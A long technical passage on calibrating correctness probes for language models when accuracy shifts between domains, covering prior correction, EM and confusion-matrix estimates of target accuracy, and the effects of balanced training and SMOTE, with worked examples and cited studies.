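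The choice of method also mattered. On OVO-Bench, the team tried Youden's J, a common rule that picks the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR. With the same eight videos, it reached only 69.6%. The rule weights the two classes equally however rare one of them is, so it ignores the base rate that the refit was meant to account for.

### Centring a model's own answers

A known base rate can also correct a language model's yes/no answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model always answered yes, so its accuracy was 50%.

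The model's margin, the difference between the values it assigns to "yes" and "no" just before answering, still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Since half the conclusions were valid, Villuri and colleagues subtracted the median margin, so that half the answers became "no". Accuracy rose to 81.0%, the same as with a threshold fitted to labelled examples, and Platt scaling did no better. For an 8-billion-parameter model, subtracting the median gave 94.7%, compared with 94.2% for the fitted threshold.

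This result concerns the model's readout, the output from which it chooses its answer, not a probe. The known base rate is the share of conclusions that are valid, not the share of questions the model gets right. Centring also produces only yes-or-no decisions, so the result doesn't show that the margins became calibrated probabilities. As with a refitted intercept, a single constant corrected the decisions without changing the ranking.

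The constant depended on the prompt's wording. A threshold fitted on one phrasing gave accuracies of 77% to 83% on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues therefore re-estimate the constant for each prompt.

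## Estimating the target accuracy without labels

Prior correction requires the model's accuracy on the target questions, but sometimes nobody has graded its answers to any of them. Several methods instead estimate the accuracy from the probe's scores. Wrong answers get low scores more often than right answers do, so under label shift, a fall in accuracy increases the share of low scores.

### Correct, average and repeat

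The mean target score is a first guess. In the running example it is 0.557, which is too high because the scores still contain the source base rate of 70%. But it is closer to the true 40% than 70% was, so the team can use it for a first prior correction and average the corrected scores to get a better guess. Saerens and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Take the source base rate as the first estimate of the target accuracy.
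2. Apply prior correction to every original target score, using the current estimate.
3. Take the mean of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the grades are missing.

| Round | Estimate used | 0.9 becomes | 0.2 becomes | New estimate |
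|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.423 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.72 | 0.067 | 0.400 |

The seventh round gives 0.404. The estimate converges to 0.40 because an estimate of 0.40 produces corrected scores of 0.72 and 0.067, which average exactly 0.40 over the 1,225 target answers.

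The estimate converges faster when the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better. The first round moves the estimate a fraction D of the distance from the source base rate to the true accuracy, where D is the difference between the mean scores of right and wrong answers. In the example, D is 0.476, and the distance is from 70% to 40%. Each later round removes about 45% of the remaining error. If the probe is useless, D is 0 and the estimate stays at 70%.

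### What the procedure maximises

Under label shift, a share π of the target activations comes from the distribution for right answers and the rest from the distribution for wrong answers. EM estimates π as the value that makes the observed target activations most probable.

Nobody knows these distributions over thousands of dimensions, but the scores make that unnecessary. By Bayes' rule, P(h | right) is proportional to p/πₛ and P(h | wrong) to (1−p)/(1−πₛ), with the same factor in both cases. That factor doesn't depend on π, so the log-likelihood is

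Σᵢ log[π·pᵢ/πₛ + (1−π)·(1−pᵢ)/(1−πₛ)] + a constant

In the example, each answer scored 0.9 contributes log(0.333 + 0.952π) and each answer scored 0.2 contributes log(2.667 − 2.381π). With 625 of the first kind and 600 of the second, the sum is largest at π = 0.40.

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, although they never saw this happen. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is global and any standard optimiser can replace EM. With two classes, the maximum is also unique unless every target score equals the source base rate, because any other score makes the log-likelihood strictly concave. The maximum can lie at 0 or 1, but EM must not start at either value, because prior correction would then set every score to that value and the estimate would never change.

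Saerens and colleagues also propose a test of whether the base rate has changed. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at the estimated and source base rates, which the test compares with a chi-square distribution. In the example the statistic is 226, well above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The test assumes label shift, so a significant result doesn't justify the correction. In the earlier covariate-shift example, the statistic would be 550, and EM would estimate an accuracy of 7%, when the true accuracy is 40%. Correcting with that estimate would raise the ECE from zero to 0.33, while correcting with the true accuracy would raise it to 0.147.

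### Counting the high scores

An older method needs no iteration. It uses only the share of target answers that score above a threshold, together with the true and false positive rates measured on the source:

π = (share scored high − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, 51.0% of target answers score 0.9, the TPR is 91.8% and the FPR is 23.8%. The estimate is 0.272/0.680 = 0.40, the same as with EM.

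The table of such rates for all classes is a confusion matrix, and with more than two classes the method solves a set of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues' version, black-box shift estimation, solves for the ratio of each class's target share to its source share instead of the target share (*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, 2023). They use these ratios as weights to retrain the classifier, but a correctness probe only needs the resulting accuracy for prior correction. A regularised variant, RLLS, adds a penalty on the estimated change in class shares, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

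The estimate can also use mean scores instead of counts. If right source answers score m₁ on average and wrong ones score m₀, the estimated target accuracy is (mean target score − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀). In the running example, this is (0.557 − 0.367)/(0.843 − 0.367), again 0.40. The three methods agree because the example has only two distinct scores. With many scores they can differ, since EM uses the whole distribution while the others reduce it to one number.

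Ungraded answers are easy to collect, but each gives less information about the target accuracy than a graded one. If the TPR and FPR were known exactly, the estimate from 1,225 ungraded answers would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, about the same as from 540 graded answers. In practice, the team measured the FPR on only 210 wrong source answers. Sampling error in the two rates raises the standard error to 3.4 points, equivalent to about 200 graded answers. Even with unlimited ungraded target answers, it would still be 2.7 points.

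Accuracy can also drift while a probe is in use. Lipton and colleagues point out that a long window of recent data gives a more precise but less current estimate. They suggest correcting only after a test has found a likely shift, because an unnecessary correction can damage the classifier.

An estimate of the accuracy also lets us estimate the calibration error without target labels. LaSCal, by Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, does this by reweighting graded source answers. In the example, each right source answer would count 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 times and each wrong one 0.60/0.30 = 2 times. The 450 right and 50 wrong answers with a score of 0.9 then count as 257 and 100, so 72% of that group is right. Doing the same for the low score gives an estimated ECE of 0.157, which equals the actual value. LaSCal then adjusts the scores to minimize the estimated error. If the label-shift assumption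 doesn't hold, the estimated error can be small while the real one is large.

### EM needs calibrated scores

EM derives a likelihood ratio from each score, so errors in the scores cause errors in the estimate. To see how large this error can be, suppose the probe in the running example ranks answers just as well, but its log-odds are twice or half what they should be. The true target accuracy is still 40%.

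| Probe | Its two scores | EM from the 70% base rate | EM from the mean source score | Counting high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds doubled | 0.99 and 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Log-odds halved | 0.75 and 0.33 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

With doubled log-odds, EM treats nearly every high-scoring answer as right, so its estimate is close to the 51% of answers that score high. Halving the log-odds causes a larger error. A high score then counts as only slightly more typical of right answers than of wrong ones, so EM can fit the many low scores only with an estimated accuracy near zero. Probes are prone to this error because the usual penalty on large weights shrinks their log-odds. Counting high scores avoids the problem because it uses measured rates at which right and wrong source answers pass the threshold, not the probe's probabilities.

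One remedy is to recalibrate the probe on held-out source answers before running EM. Alexandari and colleagues recommend bias-corrected temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a temperature and adds a constant for each class. With two classes, this is Platt scaling. Platt scaling would correct both miscalibrated probes in the table, with a slope of 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

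The constant matters because temperature scaling alone can leave the mean source score different from the source accuracy. If the team enters the source accuracy as the base rate, EM then estimates a shift even on new data from the source. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no shift, EM returns the base rate it started from only if that base rate is the mean source score. They therefore use the mean score on held-out source data instead of the share of correct labels. After Platt scaling, the mean score equals that share. As the table shows, using the mean score makes EM consistent when there is no shift, but its estimate can still be wrong when there is one.

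*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) shows how much calibration matters in practice. Its comparison uses a classifier for CIFAR-10 images, which are small pictures of ten kinds of objects, and test sets with very uneven class shares. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated changes in class shares, multiplied by 1,000, when 2,500 labelled validation images are used.

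| Method | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLLS | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

Adding a constant term to the calibration moves EM from the worst result to a better one than RLLS, but hardly changes RLLS. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere connect this with *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), in which Garg and colleagues treat both approaches as ways of matching distributions. The confusion matrix used in RLLS already provides calibration, whereas EM relies on a separate calibration step.

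LEIP, the new method in that comparison, accepts the classifier's most confident predictions without correction and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the other examples from most to least confident, corrects each one's probabilities using the class counts so far, and adds its most likely class to the counts. This works when confident predictions are almost always right. In the running example, however, a tenth of the source answers that score 0.9 are wrong, and LEIP would count every high-scoring target answer as right. Its estimate would be 51% at best.

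Some researchers disagree about which source base rate to use. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere found that counting labels worked better than averaging scores when the classifier was poorly calibrated, while Alexandari and colleagues report the opposite. Fitting Platt scaling with an intercept avoids the choice.

### How well EM has worked

When Saerens and colleagues ran EM on the artificial data they used to test prior correction, its estimates were good but biased towards the 50% share in the neural networks' training data.

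| True share | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

The likelihood test detected a change in every run that had one and in none of the ten runs that didn't. Reducing the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 made the networks' probabilities much worse, but the EM estimates of a true 20% share stayed between 20% and 27%. Across all these training-set sizes, EM overestimated the share by an average of 3.3 percentage points and the confusion-matrix method by 6.6.

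On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. On the diabetes dataset, correcting the outputs with the estimated share raised classification accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, while correcting them with the true share raised it to 78.3%. These tests, like the artificial ones, guaranteed label shift and didn't measure calibration.

*A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2021) reports that, in text classification experiments, EM improved the probabilities only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it tended to make them worse. A correctness probe has only two classes, so EM may improve its probabilities if the team has calibrated it.

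In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied the calibration of Jev, a commercial language model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They resampled five labelled datasets to create 50 different sets of class shares, applied EM to the model's probabilities and compared the ECE before and after.

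Jev has no training data for these tasks, so it has no known source base rate. Iqbal and colleagues instead used its average predictions on ungraded development examples, the same idea as the mean source score.

| Dataset | ECE before any shift | Change from EM under shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.279 | −1.8 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 0.095 | −2.7 |
| Question types (TREC-6) | 0.042 | −1.1, not significant |
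| Home-assistant requests (HWU64) | 0.036 | +0.1, not significant |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 0.007 | −0.1, not significant |

The two significant improvements were small compared with the error that remained. On hate speech, EM alone lowered the average ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Bias-corrected temperature scaling on labelled development data, followed by EM, lowered it to 0.071. The moderate shifts in the experiment added little error, mostly less than 1.5 points, so EM had little to correct. Most of Jev's error was there before the class shares changed, and EM isn't designed to remove that error.

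The starting base rate mattered here too. On financial sentiment, Jev's average prediction for "neutral" was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the texts were neutral. When Iqbal and colleagues started EM from the true class shares, the ECE on financial sentiment and hate speech was higher than with no correction for every model that hadn't been trained on the task. Scores with a systematic bias need a starting base rate with the same bias, which supports Alexandari and colleagues on this point. In a simulation with distorted probabilities, EM's estimates were worst when the probabilities were underconfident, as in the example with halved log-odds.

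Jev and the other models in this experiment aren't correctness probes. EM estimated the shares of text categories, and the ECE measured how well calibrated the probability of the model's preferred option was. A brief search found no test of EM prior estimation on correctness probes.

### When the activations have changed as well

Published averages allow a rough calculation for one correctness probe, which Xi and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. Its Brier score on TriviaQA implies that the probe gives right answers a mean score of about 0.89 and wrong ones about 0.30. On each target set, the probe's mean score differs from the accuracy by at most the ECE, which gives a range for the mean score and therefore for the estimated accuracy.

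| Question set | Mean score | Accuracy estimated under label shift | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 0.36–0.52 | 11–37% | 44.0% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.25–0.28 | Below zero | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | At most 0.14 | Below zero | 6.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.55–0.66 | 42–61% | 94.4% |

All four estimates are too low. On EntityQuestions the original scores were well calibrated, but correcting them with the estimated accuracy of zero would set them all to zero. On MATH-500 the probe was badly underconfident, and the correction would lower its scores further, because the estimated accuracy is below the source accuracy of 73% while the true accuracy is above it. Applying EM to the individual scores might give somewhat different numbers, but it relies on the same assumption about the activations.

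An accuracy estimate below 0 or above 1 is a reason to doubt the label shift assumption. This sign is lost with EM, whose estimates always stay between 0 and 1 and end up at the boundary instead. It is also lost in implementations of the confusion-matrix method that replace negative values with zero. A team should therefore check the unclipped confusion-matrix estimate before using either method.

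The video probe of Ben-Ami and colleagues shows the opposite error. At its original threshold, it called 99.3% of the target windows positive, although only 13.1% were. For any source FPR below one half, the confusion-matrix formula then gives an estimate of at least 0.986, whatever the TPR. EM would also overestimate the base rate. Its first estimate would be the mean score, 0.94, and later rounds could only raise it because it is above the source base rate of 0.688. Correcting a score of 0.94 with this first estimate would raise it to 0.99, although the scores should have been lowered substantially. These are calculations from the published figures.

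A constant offset in the log-odds can make EM's estimate completely wrong. In the earlier example, a new question format lowered the high score to 0.72 while accuracy stayed at 70%, and EM would estimate an accuracy of 0%. Counting answers that score above 0.5 would still give 70%, because the offset moves no answer across that threshold, but counting those above 0.8 would give an estimate below zero.

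Researchers who assume an offset can instead remove it using unlabelled scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes another team's study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training of the model mostly shifted all the scores in the same direction, so the team re-centred them using unlabelled inputs. EM would have converted the same shift into a change in estimated accuracy. The study also shows that no adjustment computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update of the model.

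Label-shift correction has also failed in medical imaging when the inputs changed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) applied the method of Lipton and colleagues to a probe on image models for blood samples, using images altered by a change of scanner. In all 18 scenarios, the correction lowered macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that weights every class equally. The paper attributes this to the unreliable estimate of the class shares, but also notes that favouring common classes tends to lower macro-F1. It didn't test calibration.

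### Learning the adjustment from many domains

All the methods so far assume a particular relation between source and target. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, instead learn the relation from examples. They train a second language model that takes about 20 ungraded questions and predicts how reliable the first model's confidence is on similar questions. The second model can learn, for instance, that the first is overconfident in abstract algebra.

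The method predicts a precision curve, which gives the share of answers above each of ten confidence thresholds that are correct. Its training data consisted of 20,000 mixtures of questions from labelled domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. The labels gave the true curve for each mixture, and a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to predict that curve from 20 of the mixture's questions. Training penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as equally large underestimates, because overestimates lead users to trust wrong answers.

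The table gives the average ECE on new mixtures from MMLU's 57 subjects and from XNLI, a 15-language test of whether one sentence follows from another. The last column uses each mixture's true precision curve.

| Model and dataset | Original confidence | Temperature scaling on all domains | Learned adjustment | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
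| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The learned adjustment removes between a sixth and a third of the original error. It does better at finding a threshold with a guaranteed precision. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, the second model, which had learned from other domains, used 20 unlabelled questions to predict a curve whose threshold reached 90% precision on 85% of the mixtures. A single curve for all domains succeeded on 64%, and a curve drawn from the same 20 questions with their labels succeeded on 47%.

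This approach can avoid the ambiguity between covariate shift and label shift because it uses the questions as well as the scores. Two target sets with identical score distributions can get different adjustments if one is about law and the other about physics. But the approach needs many labelled domains, and what it learns is specific to one language model, so a new model would presumably need new training.

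Its predictions are also least certain on questions unlike any in training, where a team would need them most. Li and colleagues tested this on ten XNLI domains left out of training, and the predicted curve reached 90% precision on 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for the single curve. But each XNLI domain combines a genre and a language, and the task is always the same, so these domains were not very different from the ones in training. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's own confidence on multiple-choice questions, but the same training could use a correctness probe's scores if the team has grades from enough different domains.

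## Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers

In balanced training, a team changes the mix of answers before fitting a probe so that right and wrong answers influence it equally. This is an alternative to correcting a finished probe, and it is common in research on probes.

### Three ways to balance

In the running example, the source has 490 right answers and 210 wrong ones. The simplest way to balance them is random undersampling, which means dropping randomly chosen examples from the larger class. The team keeps all 210 wrong answers and discards 280 of the right ones at random, leaving 210 of each.

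Weighting the log loss keeps every answer but counts each wrong one 490/210 ≈ 2.33 times as much as each right one. Random oversampling repeats randomly chosen wrong answers until there are 490. This has the same effect on average, because two copies of an example contribute as much loss as one copy with a weight of 2.

The team can also generate synthetic examples, usually with SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique). SMOTE takes an example h₁ from the smaller class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class, h₂, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

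h = h₁ + u(h₂ − h₁), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

Here the team would add 280 synthetic wrong answers. They would be vectors that the language model never produced.

### The base rate becomes 50%

Balancing the training set changes the base rate built into the scores from the model's accuracy to 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the log-odds of each score become the log likelihood ratio alone. In the running example, the log likelihood ratios are 1.35 and −2.23, and the scores change from 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.79 and 0.10.

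On the source, the mean score is now 0.595, although 70% of the answers are right. On the harder set, where accuracy is 40%, the mean is 0.453. With a source base rate of 50%, the formula for the ECE under label shift gives the following errors for different target accuracies:

| Target accuracy | ECE, ordinary probe | ECE, balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
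| 40% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The balanced probe is better calibrated on the harder set only because the model's accuracy there, 40%, is closer to 50% than to 70%. Balancing limits the worst case, since no target accuracy is more than 50 points from the probe's 50% base rate, but it leaves the probe miscalibrated on the questions used to train it.

### Undoing the shift

Epidemiologists often sample by class on purpose, because a random sample would contain very few patients. They call this a case-control study. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive what this does to the probabilities. Suppose a team keeps each right answer with probability a₁ and each wrong one with probability a₀. Then for every activation,

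log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the source + log(a₁/a₀)

In the example, a₁ is 210/490 and a₀ is 1, so the shift is −0.85. Adding 0.85 to every log-odds recovers the probabilities 0.90 and 0.20. For a target with a different base rate, the team adds the log-odds of that base rate instead, which is prior correction from a source base rate of 50%.

This equation concerns the true probabilities. Prentice and Pyke proved in 1979 that it also holds for a fitted logistic regression if the model is correctly specified, meaning that the true log-odds are a linear function of the inputs. Sampling by class then changes only the intercept, and the estimated weights approach the same values as with a random sample. In the earlier example with activations along a single line, the ideal probe was σ(2z + 0.85) at 70% accuracy, and balancing changes it to σ(2z). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*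 (2024) states that logistic regression is the only model of its type with this property. King and Zeng note that econometricians credit the same result to Manski and Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

### When the intercept is not enough

If the log-odds aren't linear in the inputs, balancing changes the weights as well. Fithian and Hastie use a made-up rare disease to show how harmful this can be. Half the population eats oatmeal, and 10% has a family history of the disease. Oatmeal lowers the log-odds of disease from −5 to −10 for people without a family history, but raises them from −4 to −1 for people with one. A logistic regression with one weight for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent both effects.

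The model gives oatmeal a weight of +1.4 when fitted to the whole population, but −0.83 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal appear protective. Logistic regression fits probabilities, so groups whose probabilities are near zero whatever they eat have little effect on the weights. In the whole population, everyone without a family history is in such a group. Balancing adds 3.8 to all the log-odds, which raises the risk for people in that group who don't eat oatmeal to 24%, so the group now has a larger effect on the fit. Correcting the intercept afterwards doesn't restore the sign of the weight.

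Some change of this kind is likely in a balanced probe, because correctness is unlikely to be exactly linear in a layer's activations. A team that has undersampled can guard against it by weighting each remaining right answer by 2.33, which restores the source proportions. These weights undo the balancing that class weights are usually used to create. King and Zeng report that weighting is more robust than prior correction when the regression model is misspecified and the sample is large, but slightly less precise when the model is correctly specified. Weighting also makes the usual standard errors badly wrong.

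High-dimensional activations cause a different problem, because the case-control result holds in the limit where the sample grows while the number of inputs stays fixed. With 420 answers and 5,120 numbers per activation, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training answers perfectly. The weights would then grow without limit unless large ones were penalized, so the size of the log-odds depends on the penalty as well as the data.

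Undersampling increases the shrinkage from regularization in software that sums the loss over examples, because fewer examples give a smaller total loss while the penalty stays the same. If the extra shrinkage halves the gap between the two log-odds in the example, the balanced scores become 0.68 and 0.26 instead of 0.79 and 0.10. Adding 0.85 to the log-odds to correct for the balancing then gives 0.83 and 0.45, whereas the true shares are 0.90 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.12. Platt scaling on held-out answers in their natural proportions would correct this error.

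### What balancing did to medical risk models

Medical statisticians tested balancing because many diseases are rare and researchers had started to treat the resulting imbalance in their data as a defect. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with no correction, in simulations and on data for diagnosing ovarian cancer. All three methods led models to strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer class, and none improved the AUROC. Balancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms at the usual threshold of 0.5, but so did moving the threshold instead. The comparison included ridge regression, which has the same type of penalty as most probes.

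Later results are mostly similar. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites a comparison of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, in which random resampling generally didn't raise the AUROC and led to overestimated risks. None of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE-type methods in the review reported a calibration measure, so their results couldn't have revealed this overestimation.

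Much of this damage comes from leaving the 50% base rate in the scores. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* tested a formula that corrects predictions for artificial balancing, using simulations and data from a large stroke trial. For both logistic regression and models built from decision trees, calibration was very poor without the formula and generally better with it. But the 2026 review also describes simulations in which recalibration couldn't always repair the models.

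### Prior correction after SMOTE

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared the methods on five public datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. The smaller class made up 1.4% to 35% of the data, depending on the dataset.

| Training | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 |
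| Undersampling | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 |

Liu then applied prior correction to the gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE. This should have moved the base rate from 50% back to each dataset's true share, but the average ECE did not change significantly (0.090 before, 0.096 after). On one dataset it more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities on held-out data, reduced the average ECE to 0.026.

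Liu hypothesises that SMOTE changes the distribution of inputs within the smaller class, so the shift isn't a pure label shift. This is plausible, and for activations the distortion could be large. In thousands of dimensions, an example's nearest neighbour is often almost as far away as any other example. A random point between two unrelated examples has, on average, two thirds of the variance of a real one, so synthetic wrong answers would lie closer to the middle of their class than real ones. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical models, gives the more concrete example of interpolation creating patients with impossible combinations of values.

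A second possible explanation is that, with SMOTE and class weights, prior correction removed a shift that was mostly absent from the scores. In the dataset where the correction did most harm, 23.9% of examples were positive. A model calibrated for a base rate of 50% would have an ECE of 0.26 × (1 − D) there, or about 0.13 if D is 0.5. Undersampling did produce an ECE of 0.123, averaged over both types of model, but the ECE was only 0.024 with SMOTE and 0.039 with class weights. Liu's explanation can't account for the class-weight result, because class weights don't change the distribution of inputs. The tree models may have fitted their training data so closely that extra weight on one class made little difference.

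A probe that separates its training answers almost perfectly could behave the same way. Its training loss is close to zero whatever the class weights, so its base rate may not be 50%. The team can check this by scoring held-out source answers in their natural proportions. In the running example, balancing should lower the mean score from 0.70 to 0.595. If the mean stays near 0.70, subtracting a base rate of 50% would be a mistake.

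Liu's worst result came from undersampling the dataset with 1.4% positives, which raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. He attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 examples, because a control model trained on equally few examples did just as badly. But the control's training set also had a base rate of 50%. A model that gave every example a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.486 on this dataset. The shifted base rate could therefore explain the whole error, with the small sample contributing by weakening the classifier.

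### Why probe researchers balance anyway

Most probe studies test whether activations contain information about correctness, and the probe's probabilities are only a by-product. Balancing the data makes this easier to test. When a model is right 6.6% of the time, a probe that calls every answer wrong is 93.4% accurate. On balanced data, the same probe would be 50% accurate, which is clearly no better than chance.

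A fixed base rate also makes scores comparable between probes. If balancing has worked, a score of 0.79 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.86 whether the language model was right on 70% of the training questions or on 20%. Any calibrated probe orders answers by likelihood ratio, but with balancing the order also holds between probes with different training accuracies. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces how models acquire and retain knowledge, relies on something similar. It pairs one right answer with one wrong answer for every question, fits a logistic probe, and reports the average score of the right answers as a measure of retained knowledge. With unbalanced training, that average would rise with the model's accuracy even if the activations separated the answers no better.

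Undersampling the larger class adds less uncertainty than the amount of discarded data suggests. If both classes have the same spread, the variance of the difference between their average activations is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Undersampling the running example raises this variance by 40%. For 10,000 answers at 6.6% accuracy, it discards 87% of the data but doesn't quite double the variance, because most of the variance already came from having only 660 right answers.

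Epidemiologists accept such losses because sampling by class saves them expensive measurements. King and Zeng find equal shares close to optimal in many situations when both classes are equally easy to collect, but they recommend using as much data as possible if the extra examples cost nothing. A probe team has to grade an answer to learn its class, so discarding answers wastes grading it has already done, while class weights let it use every graded answer.

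Three other papers from 2026 also trained probes on balanced sets. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used 512 passing and 512 failing programs. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each of four concepts, one of which was the truth of a statement. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted penalised logistic probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would rescue a direct answer. Copying rescued the answer for only 17% of activations in one model and 28% in another.

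These papers evaluate their probes by AUROC or classification accuracy, which is reasonable for their purposes, but the probes' scores need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities. At a true base rate of 17%, a score of 0.5 from a probe trained on balanced data should be read as 0.17. For the programs of Campos and colleagues, the correction depends on the target. Qwen3-Coder-30B passed the tests on 55% of one benchmark's programs and on 24% of those in C++, so under label shift a score of 0.5 would mean 0.55 for the first group and 0.24 for the second.

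### Pooling domains with different accuracy

Teams often train one probe on several domains, hoping it will work more widely. If the model's accuracy differs between domains, the probe can improve its scores just by detecting the domain.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about films with 80% accuracy and 500 about tax law with 20% accuracy. In both domains, one feature of the activation is present for 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Another feature indicates the question's domain. The two domains together have 500 right and 500 wrong answers, so the data is already balanced overall.

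| Domain | Feature | Right | Wrong | Score, pooled training | Score, balanced within domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Present | 240 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Films | Absent | 160 | 60 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Tax law | Present | 60 | 160 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Tax law | Absent | 40 | 240 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The pooled probe is perfectly calibrated, both overall and in each domain. Its AUROC is 0.83 overall but only 0.60 within either domain. Most of the pairs behind the pooled figure compare an answer about films with one about tax law, or are easy for another reason related to the domains' accuracies. A probe that detected only the domain would have an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.50 within each domain.

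A probe can legitimately use a question's domain to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. If the model is right on 80% of film questions, a good estimate should reflect that. This is presumably part of why Kadavath and colleagues' predictor improved so much on arithmetic once its training included arithmetic.

The probe can be miscalibrated in new domains. Suppose the team applies it to medical questions whose activations the probe treats like those of film questions, but which the model gets right only 20% of the time. If the other feature works as before, the mean score is 0.78 and the ECE is 0.58, because the probe scores the answers as if the model were as accurate on medicine as on films.

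Anything that marks a type of question can serve as this kind of cue. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states didn't beat every predictor that uses only the visible text across questions, but they still carried a signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question.

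### Balancing within each domain

To remove the domain cue, the team has to balance each domain separately. It could weight the 100 wrong film answers and the 100 right tax law answers by 4. The domain then no longer predicts correctness, so the probe has to rely on the other feature. Its scores become 0.60 and 0.40 in both domains. The pooled AUROC falls to 0.60 because the domains no longer contribute to it, but the probe separates right from wrong answers within each domain as well as before.

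Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers makes calibration worse on the known domains. The probe is underconfident by 0.29 on films and overconfident by 0.29 on tax law. These errors cancel when the two domains are combined, so the overall ECE is still zero. If the team knows each domain's accuracy, it can restore all four original scores by adding log 4 to the log-odds for films and subtracting log 4 for tax law. On the medical questions, the balanced probe's error without correction is 0.29, compared with 0.58 for the pooled probe. But if the model had been right on 80% of those questions, the pooled probe would have been perfectly calibrated and the balanced probe would have been off by 0.29.

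Simple factual probes often learn a direction specific to one topic. To avoid this, Palit and colleagues pooled statements about cities, counterfactuals and Spanish–English translations and balanced them by topic.

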